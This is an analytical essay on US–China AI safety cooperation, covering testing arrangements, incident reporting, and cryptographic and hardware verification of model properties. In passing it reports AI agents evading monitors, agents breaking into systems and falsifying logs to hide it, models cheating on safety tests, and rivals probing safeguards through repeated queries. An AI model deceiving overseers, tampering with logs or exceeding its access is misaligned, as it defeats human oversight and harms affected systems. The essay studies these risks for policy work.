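Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record common knowledge. Research on verification is also relatively safe because a developer's claim about a system can be confirmed without teaching anyone how to build it. For example, a method for proving how much computing power went into training a model probably doesn't improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of verification with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest that developers of verification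 tools publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws in it, to make it harder for a partner to hide a backdoor.

That reasoning holds better for designing a verification method than for using one. American and Chinese engineers could design a meter for AI chips without entering each other's data centres, but somebody would eventually have to install it and check that it worked. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors certifying computing power could also learn about a building's security systems. The parties would face the same trade-off as Khrushchev did over seismic inspections.

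Confirming a claim can also inform a rival, even if the proof contains no new technical information. If a developer says it has a million chips and its rival only half believes it, proof of the number may change the rival's plans.

Protocols are safe to share partly because they convey so little. A shared rule that developers must test models for hacking skills before release doesn't show whether any developer has run the test, or what it found. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to compare the benefits of cooperation in the four areas, so a discloser can't tell from their risk ranking whether a riskier exchange would be worth making. A joint test of a model's hacking skills, for example, ranks as riskier than a joint protocol, but it would also give a rival far stronger evidence of what the model can do.

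How much a collaboration reveals probably depends more on its specific subject than on the broader area it falls in. A shared test of whether models give biased answers reveals almost nothing of military value, while a detailed protocol for handling dangerous pathogens could reveal a lot. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this in several places. They based their ratings on reasoning and examples, and did not measure what partners in past projects learned from each other.

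They also find that the software that runs a test is much safer to share than the test itself. AISI's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot* are platforms of this kind, and an international network of AI safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. Rival governments could run the same platform with their own secret questions, and each would still know how the other had set up the runs and counted the scores.

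### Who should run the test

A developer can test its own model more thoroughly than anyone else can, without having to reveal secrets to outsiders. But rivals have the least reason to believe a developer's own results, because it gains from looking strong to customers and safe to regulators.

An institute run by the developer's government has no product to sell, but a foreign rival will see it as part of the same side. Its reports are most convincing when the findings are embarrassing to its own country, such as a failure of a domestic model's safeguards. When a model is public, the rival's institute can test it directly, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. The rival then doesn't need to trust the discloser's testers, but it may be unable to remove the safeguards or confirm that the discloser has no stronger version.

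A third country could test both sides' models if both trusted it. Britain has the skill, but Beijing would be very unlikely to treat a close American ally as neutral. Singapore might be more acceptable and has built its own testing software, though it would need a large team able to attack a frontier model with the safeguards off. Such a team would learn both rivals' weaknesses, and both would want to spy on it.

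An international testing body would have the same problem on a larger scale. The nearest precedent is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Thirty countries contributed to it, including the United States and China. The report summarised research, so its contributors did not need access to anyone's secret models. Staff of a testing body would need that access, and the American and Chinese governments would each suspect some of them of working for the other.

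The remaining option is for both rivals to run agreed tasks on their own models and swap the results. Neither would have to send the other its model or any test questions about weapons. Each could first publish a hash commitment to its results and reveal them only once both commitments were public, so that neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's. Even then, neither could prove that it had reported its results honestly.

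Parallel testing does little to reassure a rival about the other side's models. It is much more useful for warning a rival of a danger, because the rival can observe the danger in its own laboratory. If Chinese testers see a Chinese agent evade its monitors on an agreed task, they don't need to take American warnings about such agents on trust.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), both sides described their views on the risks and their domestic measures. China also protested against American technology restrictions and asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. That November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.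 No further official round had taken place by May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart the talks, a month after Mythos Preview had alarmed governments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, he spoke of an "incident line" and of protocols that would let both sides agree on the leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

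The Washington summit later that week produced a nearly identical sentence from each government, both reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each government announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text used the term "AI".

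Neither text defined an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would staff the line on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent entering computers in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

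The hardest use of the channel would be to convince a rival that an intrusion was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem after OpenAI's agents had broken into several systems, including an Australian government health portal. If such agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The agents' activity logs would be the obvious evidence, but they may be unreliable, since the nearly 700 agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July had tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A state that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim an accident, so the rival would want details that its own investigators could check on the affected computers.

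Some incidents are hard to report without revealing sensitive information, even when nobody is attacked. The Chinese state broadcaster's programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) relayed an American news report that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot helped an analyst misidentify its cargo as nuclear material. Other militaries could learn from a full account of that mistake, but it would also show them how American intelligence analysts use AI and where their checks fail.

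It is doubtful that the channel was working that autumn. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, said in the same programme that he understood it had already started. But in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, which suggests that Rudd spoke too early or had heard of an informal arrangement.

### Liu Chong's proposal for a common language

Liu Chong directs a technology research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Shortly after the September summit, he proposed that the two countries begin with a shared vocabulary for AI risk. The Korean journalist Choi Heon-gyu summarised the plan in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on an account in the *South China Morning Post*.

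Liu argues that the two countries need to agree on when a model's independent action becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. In his view, they can do this without adopting each other's industrial policy or sharing their core technology and model weights. He would rather adjust the response as risks change than fix abstract red lines, because he thinks the technology moves too fast for a clear boundary between safe and unsafe. He also wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if technological competition gets worse.

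This fits well with what Bucknall and colleagues recommend, since agreed definitions are a kind of protocol and reveal almost nothing. Liu's question about incidents is the one the September texts left open.

He also argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed, meaning that outsiders can't download and examine them. He has a point, since many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American institute can study those models directly, while a Chinese institute has no comparable way to study Mythos Preview. But Chinese companies publish fewer safety test results. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* cites the Beijing consultancy Concordia, which found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. Chinese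 companies must register their models and obtain approval before release, but the law doesn't require them to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. American companies could therefore start by disclosing more about their closed models, and Chinese companies could start by publishing more test results.

Other Chinese scholars have made compatible suggestions. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, proposes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. A rehearsal could use an imaginary model to avoid revealing much about real ones, but each side would see how the other's officials make decisions in a crisis. Li also thinks China could share its experience of regulating algorithms, synthetic media and AI agents, and learn from American practice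 in deploying frontier models safely. In an article republished by CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests organising the talks around malfunctions, systemic risks and misuse by nonstate actors. The last category would let both governments discuss attackers without discussing their own armed forces.

CISS and Brookings have laid some groundwork for a common vocabulary. They have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*). Because they published these reports separately, the two sides may understand each other's definitions without having adopted the same ones.

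Official Chinese statements are less accommodating. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) explains that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. On 13 September, before the summit, a Chinese regulator published an article by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, that named Claude Mythos among American models posing security risks. Chen listed threats to Communist Party rule alongside attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of sensitive information and military competition. The law professor Henry Gao, quoted in 聯合新聞網's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*, read the article as a sign that Beijing would make no concessions on control of data or the security of the regime. If he is right, even a well-designed exchange could fail when a test or an incident report involves political control.

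### The Shenzhen meeting and its aftermath

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He was describing an exchange of testing procedures and did not mention scores or test questions. Such procedures could range from a harmless reporting format to a sensitive new elicitation method, and Bessent did not specify which he meant.

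Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

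The most specific result came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would exclude many decisions. Like most promises about intention, the agreement would be hard for a rival to check, and Bessent described no way to do so. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference that day, but no published text shows what they were.

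Press accounts of the meeting do not describe an exchange of testing practices or an agreed definition of an incident, though officials may have discussed both in private. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Bessent's interview also suggests why a Chinese institute might hesitate to send its results to Washington. Frudd reports that Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks, called the models dangerous, and said America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay ahead. If Chinese testers reported that one of their models was good at hacking, they would have to expect American officials to cite the report to argue for further chip restrictions.

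## Proving a property without exposing the model or the weapon

If two governments test their own models and exchange scores, neither can check that the other's scores are true. An inspector could check, but would learn far more than the scores. Nuclear arms control has an extreme version of the same problem, and a group of physicists and computer scientists has worked out a possible solution.

### The warhead problem

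If a treaty limits nuclear warheads as well as the missiles that carry them, inspectors must be able to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the weapons. But a measurement that can distinguish a warhead from a good dummy also reveals a lot about how to build a warhead.

Most proposals for verifying nuclear warheads have relied on an *information barrier*, a machine that takes the secret measurement and shows only a green or red light. As Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), neither side can easily trust such a machine. The host has to be sure it leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure the host, which probably keeps the machine between visits, hasn't rigged the light.

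They proposed never recording the secret, and using a zero-knowledge proof instead, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In their example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. In private, she prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs, finds that they all match, and concludes that the tenth probably does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob never knew how many marbles were already in those buckets, so he can't work out from the totals how many came from the bags.

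### How the inspection works

For warheads, the marbles become neutrons. The same three researchers published the idea in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out an inspection in detail:

1. **Choose a reference.** The inspector names a warhead that is almost certainly genuine, for example one on a missile in active service. The host claims that all the other items are identical to it.
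2. **Preload the detectors.** The detectors contain tiny droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host works alone, and gives each detector the bubbles that the warhead would keep it from collecting. Suppose that the two sides have agreed on a final count of 1,200, and that the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would produce 500 bubbles at one position. The host preloads that detector with 700.
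3. **Shuffle.** The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which item.
4. **Expose and count.** The host puts each item in a neutron beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of bubbles that the reference would produce at some position and $N_{\text{item}}$ the number that the inspected item produces, the final count there is

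$$(N_{\max} - N_{\text{ref}}) + N_{\text{item}},$$

which equals $N_{\max}$ when the two items match. In the example, a genuine warhead adds 500 bubbles to the 700 and brings the count to 1,200. The count is the same at every position, just as if nothing had stood in the beam, so the inspector sees a blank image with some random noise. A dummy that let through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles would give 1,350, and the noise is only about 35.

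The shuffle protects the inspector from a dishonest host, who could preload a set of detectors to suit a dummy so that the dummy also produces a blank image. The host doesn't know whether the inspector will put that set behind the dummy or behind the reference, so with one reference and one dummy, the cheating goes undetected half the time. Over five rounds, the chance that it goes undetected falls to 1 in 32, and Glaser (2015) accordingly gives the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

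Philippe and colleagues also worked out the host's best strategy with $n$ items, which is to make every item except the reference a dummy. If a mismatch escapes notice with probability $\beta$, the host's chance of success in one round is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With ten items and $\beta = 0.1$ this comes to 19 percent, and the inspector can demand more rounds. Cheating could also reveal the host's secrets, because a mismatch leaves features of the objects in the image.

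The procedure shows that the items are identical, but not that any of them is a warhead. If the reference were a dummy, identical dummies would pass. The inspector therefore needs evidence beyond the measurements that the reference is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a later design that measures the objects differently but still requires such evidence. Inspectors pick a weapon at random and trust that it is real because of where they found it, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies.

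The experimental evidence so far is modest. Computer simulations suggested that the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Philippe and colleagues then tested it on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium, with seven detectors, one viewing angle and one beam energy. They could distinguish a matching arrangement of cubes from altered ones. A real warhead is much more complicated, and a real inspection would also need guards and seals to prevent anyone from swapping the reference.

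### One test of an AI model, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that the copy of its model used by a group of hospitals will not write exploits. A rival wants to test this claim with 200 secret requests, and both agree that the model passes if it refuses at least 198. The developer won't share the model, and the rival won't share the requests because the developer could train the model to refuse exactly those.

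They could run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. Chipmakers sell the technology as Confidential Computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe how several parties can use it to share information for one purpose only. Applied to the hospitals' model, the procedure would go like this:

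1. The developer publishes a hash commitment to the model, covering its weights, its safeguards and its standing instructions.
2. Both sides read the test program. It loads the model, puts the 200 requests to it, grades the answers and prints one word. The developer checks that the program cannot print anything else, and the rival checks that the grading is fair.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the rival encrypts its requests. The chip proves which program it has loaded by signing the program's fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. Only then do the two sides release the keys to their data.
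4. The enclave checks that the model matches the published commitment, then runs the test.
5. It prints "pass" or "fail" and signs the result together with the fingerprints of the model and the program.

| | Developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees** | The test program and the result | The test program, the model's fingerprint and the result |
| **Never sees** | The requests | The weights, the safeguards or the model's answers |
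| **Must trust** | That the chip leaks no weights, and that the result gives away little | That nobody has extracted the chip's key or tampered with the chip |

A single "pass" gives the rival little information, but repeated tests can give it much more. If the rival may submit a new set of requests every day, it can use each set to try one kind of attack and slowly map where the safeguards are weak. The developer should therefore limit the number of tests as well as the length of each answer. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that even a series of routine certificates can reveal how fast a laboratory is working, especially when combined with satellite images and records of power use. He wants designers to measure what their systems leak under repeated questions before governments rely on those systems.

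### Can rivals trust the chip?

The developer can sign a false "pass" if it extracts the chip's secret key, and the rival can steal the model if it breaks into the enclave. The security record of such hardware is discouraging. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

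Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its version to resist advanced physical attacks, and in this test one of the two sides would control the building that houses the chip. In 2024, Nvidia's version also worked only on single-chip setups, though later chips may have removed that limit. A Chinese government would also object that an American company designed the chip.

Baker and colleagues describe a less elegant arrangement that might suit hostile states better. The rival supplies the chips, and guards and operates them in an inner room. The developer controls an outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets out only the agreed answer. Each side then relies mainly on its own guards instead of a manufacturer's promises. This would be slow and expensive, but feasible for one important test of one model.

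In at least one relevant pilot, AISI used enclaves to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. All three were willing partners, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well an enclave would resist a state that wanted to break it.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof would let the rival check the result without trusting the hardware. The developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the model with the published commitment gave the stated answers. The proof turns the very long series of simple calculations behind each answer into equations. The rival tests these equations at random points, which serve the same purpose as the inspector's shuffle, and a false calculation would almost certainly show up.

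In the usual form of a zero-knowledge proof, though, the developer has to run the model on the test questions, and so sees them. The rival's 200 requests would lose their value after one use. These proofs therefore suit tests whose questions both sides already know or the rival is willing to reveal.

They are also slow to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Without a proof, a modern AI chip should complete the same run in about a second or less.

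The same paper proposes a much faster method. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals one path through the network for checking. That path includes some of the model's weights. A developer might accept that leak once, but a rival that could repeatedly demand new paths would collect more and more of the model.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), on proofs about a model's training, tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving the covered calculations took 15.7 seconds on the smallest model and 130.6 seconds on the largest. Proving time grew about eightfold while model size grew about a hundredfold. Committing to the weights took roughly another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

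Proving can also go faster if many computers share the work. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer, or stage of a model's calculation, its own small proof. Fingerprints of the data passing between layers link the proofs, so separate machines can prove all the layers at once. The published proof sizes are for layers up to 768 numbers wide, about the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

The largest openly published models have around a trillion parameters, some 77 times as many as the largest model in the *zkLLMPoT* test. At the rate measured there, committing to a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half, which is manageable because a developer needs to do it only once per version. Long tests are harder to prove. No model has completed AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If every 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds to prove, proving one attempt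 would take almost 90 days on the same equipment, even for a model of only 13 billion parameters.

This estimate is crude and probably low. In the *zkLLMPoT* measurements, more than half of the proving time on models of about a billion parameters went into one part of the attention calculation, which relates every token to the others. The computation for that part grows with the square of the text's length. The proof would also cover only the model, so the rival would need another reason to believe that the simulated network behaved as described.

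For now, zero-knowledge proofs are practical for short questions to small models. An enclave runs the model normally and signs the result, so it can handle a frontier model and a long test if both sides trust the hardware.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A signed "pass" applies to the model with a particular fingerprint, much as the blank image in a warhead inspection applies to items that match the reference. The rival still has to check that the model the hospitals use has that fingerprint.

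Scher and Thiergart suggest running the everyday model in an enclave too. The enclave's chip would sign the fingerprint of whatever it runs, and an outsider could compare this with the fingerprint from the test. They expect such checks to require the developer's participation but not its honesty. A weaker method is to query the public version and see whether it performs like the tested one.

Developers change their models often, and any change produces a new fingerprint. That is useful when the change matters. For example, AISI's newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an attack that the April version could not, and it would have had a different fingerprint under the same product name. But a trivial correction would also make the old certificate useless. Secure records of every modification could show that the new model differs from the tested one in only a few respects, though the rival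 would still have to judge whether those differences matter.

### Is there another model?

The developer may keep a second model that never enters the enclave. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verifying an AI agreement into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work happened as described;
- confirm that the declared models have the required properties;
- look for undeclared work in known data centres;
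- look for data centres that nobody has declared.

The enclave test deals with the second task and part of the first. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre, and the other figure will hardly matter. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

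| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of what they run | Poor security record, and repairs may require new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Imprecise, so a small share of hidden work could escape |
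| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and technical surveillance | Hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their paper had not gone through formal peer review, and they present the layers as options to develop.

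A more basic limit for anyone worried about attack is that the scheme is designed to detect large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for months. It might detect a state training a second frontier model, but it would miss a copy of the first model with its safeguards removed. Running one copy takes far less computing, as the low cost of AISI's Zero Energy runs shows.

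As one remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strict enough to keep all copies of a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre. The rival would have to believe that this security was in place from the moment training finished, since a copy made on the first day would work as well as a later one. For existing models such as Mythos Preview, it is probably too late to prove that no other copy exists.

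### Does the test measure the right thing?

The 198 refusals show only that the safeguards resist the requests the rival tried. Secrecy makes this weakness worse, because both sides have to approve the program in advance, while good testers change their approach as they learn how a model behaves. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves might allow such testing, and even fine-tuning, but the two sides would have to agree on much more complicated rules about what the testers may run and see. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system did not fail on purpose.

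Sealed hardware is better at proving what a model has done, which can help a developer warn others about a danger. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, consider a developer whose model tries to cheat on its safety tests. With a verifiable record of the incident, the developer could rebut any suspicion that it was exaggerating to slow others down, without having to prove that it had no other models.

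Even with a perfect proof, governments must decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley fears a cycle in which they cannot accept that doubt. A state restricts access because it fears spying, the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the deal a reason to demand stricter checks, and those checks make the fear of spying worse. Zero-knowledge methods might slow this cycle by revealing less in each check, but an opponent could still object that the proof covers too little.

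### FlexHEGs and weapons that only defend

Weapons are in one way easier to verify than models, because nobody can copy a missile battery the way they can copy a model file. Aarne and Petrie suggest a state could prove that an AI-controlled weapon will act only in defense.

They would use a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed device that pairs an AI chip with a small second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The second processor observes what the AI chip runs and can sign statements about it. In a stricter version, it can also block anything that breaks agreed rules, and changing those rules requires signatures from all or most of the parties. The device disables itself if it detects tampering.

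Suppose a drone is flown by a future language model that its owner has trained to refuse offensive missions, and the FlexHEG proves to a rival that the drone is running this model. If the device only verifies which model is running, the owner can stop giving proofs at any moment and send the drone to attack. The drone should refuse even after the owner changes its mind if the device also enforces the use of that model.

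Aarne and Petrie rank this among the most speculative ideas in their report, and I agree. "Defensive" is again hard to define. They ask whether a strike on missiles inside an enemy's territory would count as defence, and hope that training could settle such cases. The chip would also have difficulty detecting whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs, and an owner could falsely tell the model that an invasion has begun.

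The owner could also replace the guarded chip with an ordinary one when war breaks out. To rule this out, the rival would have to examine how the chip connects to the drone's sensors, engines and weapons. That knowledge would help it shoot the drone down, so the transparency–security trade-off now applies to the wiring instead of the model.

The rival must also trust the FlexHEG itself. One proposal is for each bloc to build its own security processor, with every signal passing through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Another is to take finished devices apart at random. If inspectors examine a share $p$ of all devices and an attacker has compromised $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

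$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Aarne and Petrie calculate that checking one device in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices about 63 percent of the time, but a batch of ten only about 1 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a state that needs thousands of altered drones, but a poor one against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

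### Active shields

The engineer Eric Drexler wrote in 1987 that "defense has required weapons that are also useful for offense", and looked to new technology to change this. He proposed *active shields*, weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. Patell and Guest (2026) develop this proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Besides costly signals of good intentions, they consider ways to make such an attack difficult or impossible.

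An active shield would fire only after its sensors had confirmed an enemy attack, so its owner could not use it for a first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a pre-emptive attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Nuclear weapons already carry locks that prevent unauthorised firing. These locks show that a state can lock a weapon reliably, but they restrain individual soldiers, while an active shield has to restrain the state that owns it.

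Patell and Guest set out conditions that active shields would have to meet before a rival had much reason to feel safe.

**The rival must be able to verify that the weapon is an active shield, that nobody can remove its lock, and that the owner isn't building unconstrained versions elsewhere.** The warhead method would be of limited help. It could show that a hundred interceptors are identical to a reference, but the rival would have to know that the reference has a working lock. Finding a warhead on a deployed missile is good evidence that it is genuine, but finding an interceptor in a battery isn't evidence that its lock works, so somebody would have to open one. The least revealing solution may be for the two sides to design the lock together and keep the rest of the weapon secret, though the rival would still need proof that the lock controls the trigger.

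**Active shields must make up a large enough share of the arsenal.** If the owner also has many ordinary weapons, it can attack with those. A small share of shields might even make things worse, because a state could strike first with ordinary missiles and then use its shields to shoot down the missiles its rival fires back. Aarne and Petrie name advanced missile defence as a technology that could foreseeably undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, and a lock on the interceptors would not prevent this. Even if a shield does only what its owner claims, a rival would have to look at the whole arsenal to judge whether the shield made it safer.

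**The shields must be designed so that neither side can deceive them.** An owner that wanted to attack could feed the sensors false evidence of an enemy strike to unlock its weapons. An enemy could hide a real strike so that they stay locked. Patell and Guest suggest that hiding an attack may often be easier, because jamming a signal takes less than forging one. Designers must therefore decide what a shield should do when its sensors go silent. The owner could cut the cable if silence unlocks the weapons, while the enemy could jam the sensors and then attack if silence keeps them locked. Negotiations would suffer too, since each side has a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

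Patell and Guest think an imperfect shield might be enough if the weapons would probably work in defence and probably fail in a first strike. A rival already unsure whether the United States could or would attack may need only a little more reassurance. But Patell and Guest admit that active shields would need a lot of technical work and are far outside current security policy.

### "No first strike" and geofencing

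Much of the difficulty comes from the rule itself, because to obey "no first strike", a weapon has to determine whether an attack is under way and who started it. Radar may show missiles in the air, but not whether they are a first strike or a reply to one. Experienced officers can get this wrong. A machine-learning system can too, and an opponent can also design inputs to fool it.

Geofencing is a much simpler rule. It disables a weapon inside or outside a defined area, so the weapon only has to determine its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that switches itself off if it enters a rival's airspace, even though it has the range to reach its target. They expect states to find such a rule easier to agree on and harder to cheat.

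An owner could still try to deceive the weapon with false navigation signals, and the rival would still have to verify the lock. But the rival could at least watch the weapon shut down at an agreed line during an exercise. A similar test would be much harder to arrange for a rule about first strikes.

The simpler rule, geofencing, also sacrifices more military capability. A Minuteman III that cannot enter enemy airspace cannot be used to retaliate, so it no longer deters a nuclear attack, and no state that depends on retaliation would accept the lock. Geofencing makes more sense for interceptors, patrol drones and other weapons used over their owner's territory. Two states that dispute a border would first have to agree on the map that sets the geofence.

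A rough software equivalent is a flaw-finding model that accepts only its users' own code, like the hospitals' copy. The rival can understand this rule, and an enclave could help prove that the model follows it. But the rule limits only which code the model examines, and many organisations run the same programs. A flaw that the model finds on a hospital's Linux server may also exist on the rival's servers, where anyone who reads the model's report can exploit it.

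## Sharing defensive tools or access with a rival

Sending the rival in that example a repaired version of Linux is safer than sending it the model's report on the flaw. Administrators can install the repair without learning how the flaw works, whereas the report would explain the flaw and protect no one until someone acted on it. This advantage shrinks when the rival can reverse-engineer the product it receives or query it at length.

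| Product | What the rival gains | What the rival can extract | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaired software** | A closed flaw | The location of the flaw, by comparing the old and new versions | No, but the secret loses value as other users install the repair |
| **Copy of a detection tool** | Warning of attacks on its networks | The tool's blind spots, by testing attacks against it in private | No |
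| **Remote access to a restricted model** | A search of its own code for flaws | Answers on which to train another model, and ways past the safeguards | Yes, except for the answers it has already collected |

Sharing a description of a detection tool is often safer than sharing the tool itself. An attacker with a copy can test attacks against it in private, while one who knows only the published detection rate has to test them on a live network, where each failure may raise an alarm. If one attack in a thousand gets past the detector, an attacker who tries 5,000 variants on a copy has a 99 percent chance of finding one that works.

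The owner could keep the detector on its own computers and let the rival send in suspicious files. That would limit how many experiments the rival could run on the detector, but the rival would have to show the owner what was happening on the rival's networks. Remote access to a flaw-finding model has the same drawback, since the user sends its source code to the model's owner. Both sides therefore need some reason to trust the arrangement.

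### Permissive action links

During the Cold War, the United States helped the Soviet Union guard its nuclear weapons by sharing the idea of the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers might have seized one. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt them.

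The United States had an interest in telling the Soviet Union about its code locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The disclosure also revealed very little. Knowing that American weapons had code locks did not give the Soviets the codes, and a lock does not make a weapon more accurate or powerful. The main objection concerns an indirect risk. A government that trusts its locks may feel free to move weapons closer to the front or keep more of them on alert.

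Ding (2024) asks in *Keep your enemies safer* why states have shared some nuclear safety technologies and withheld others, although an accident anywhere threatens everyone. He argues that the choice depends partly on how complex the technology is. Early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that competent engineers could build their own after hearing the general idea. Later versions sit deep inside the warhead and disable it after tampering or too many wrong codes. To help a rival with one of these, American engineers would have to discuss how a warhead arms, and the rival's engineers would have to discuss their own warhead design.

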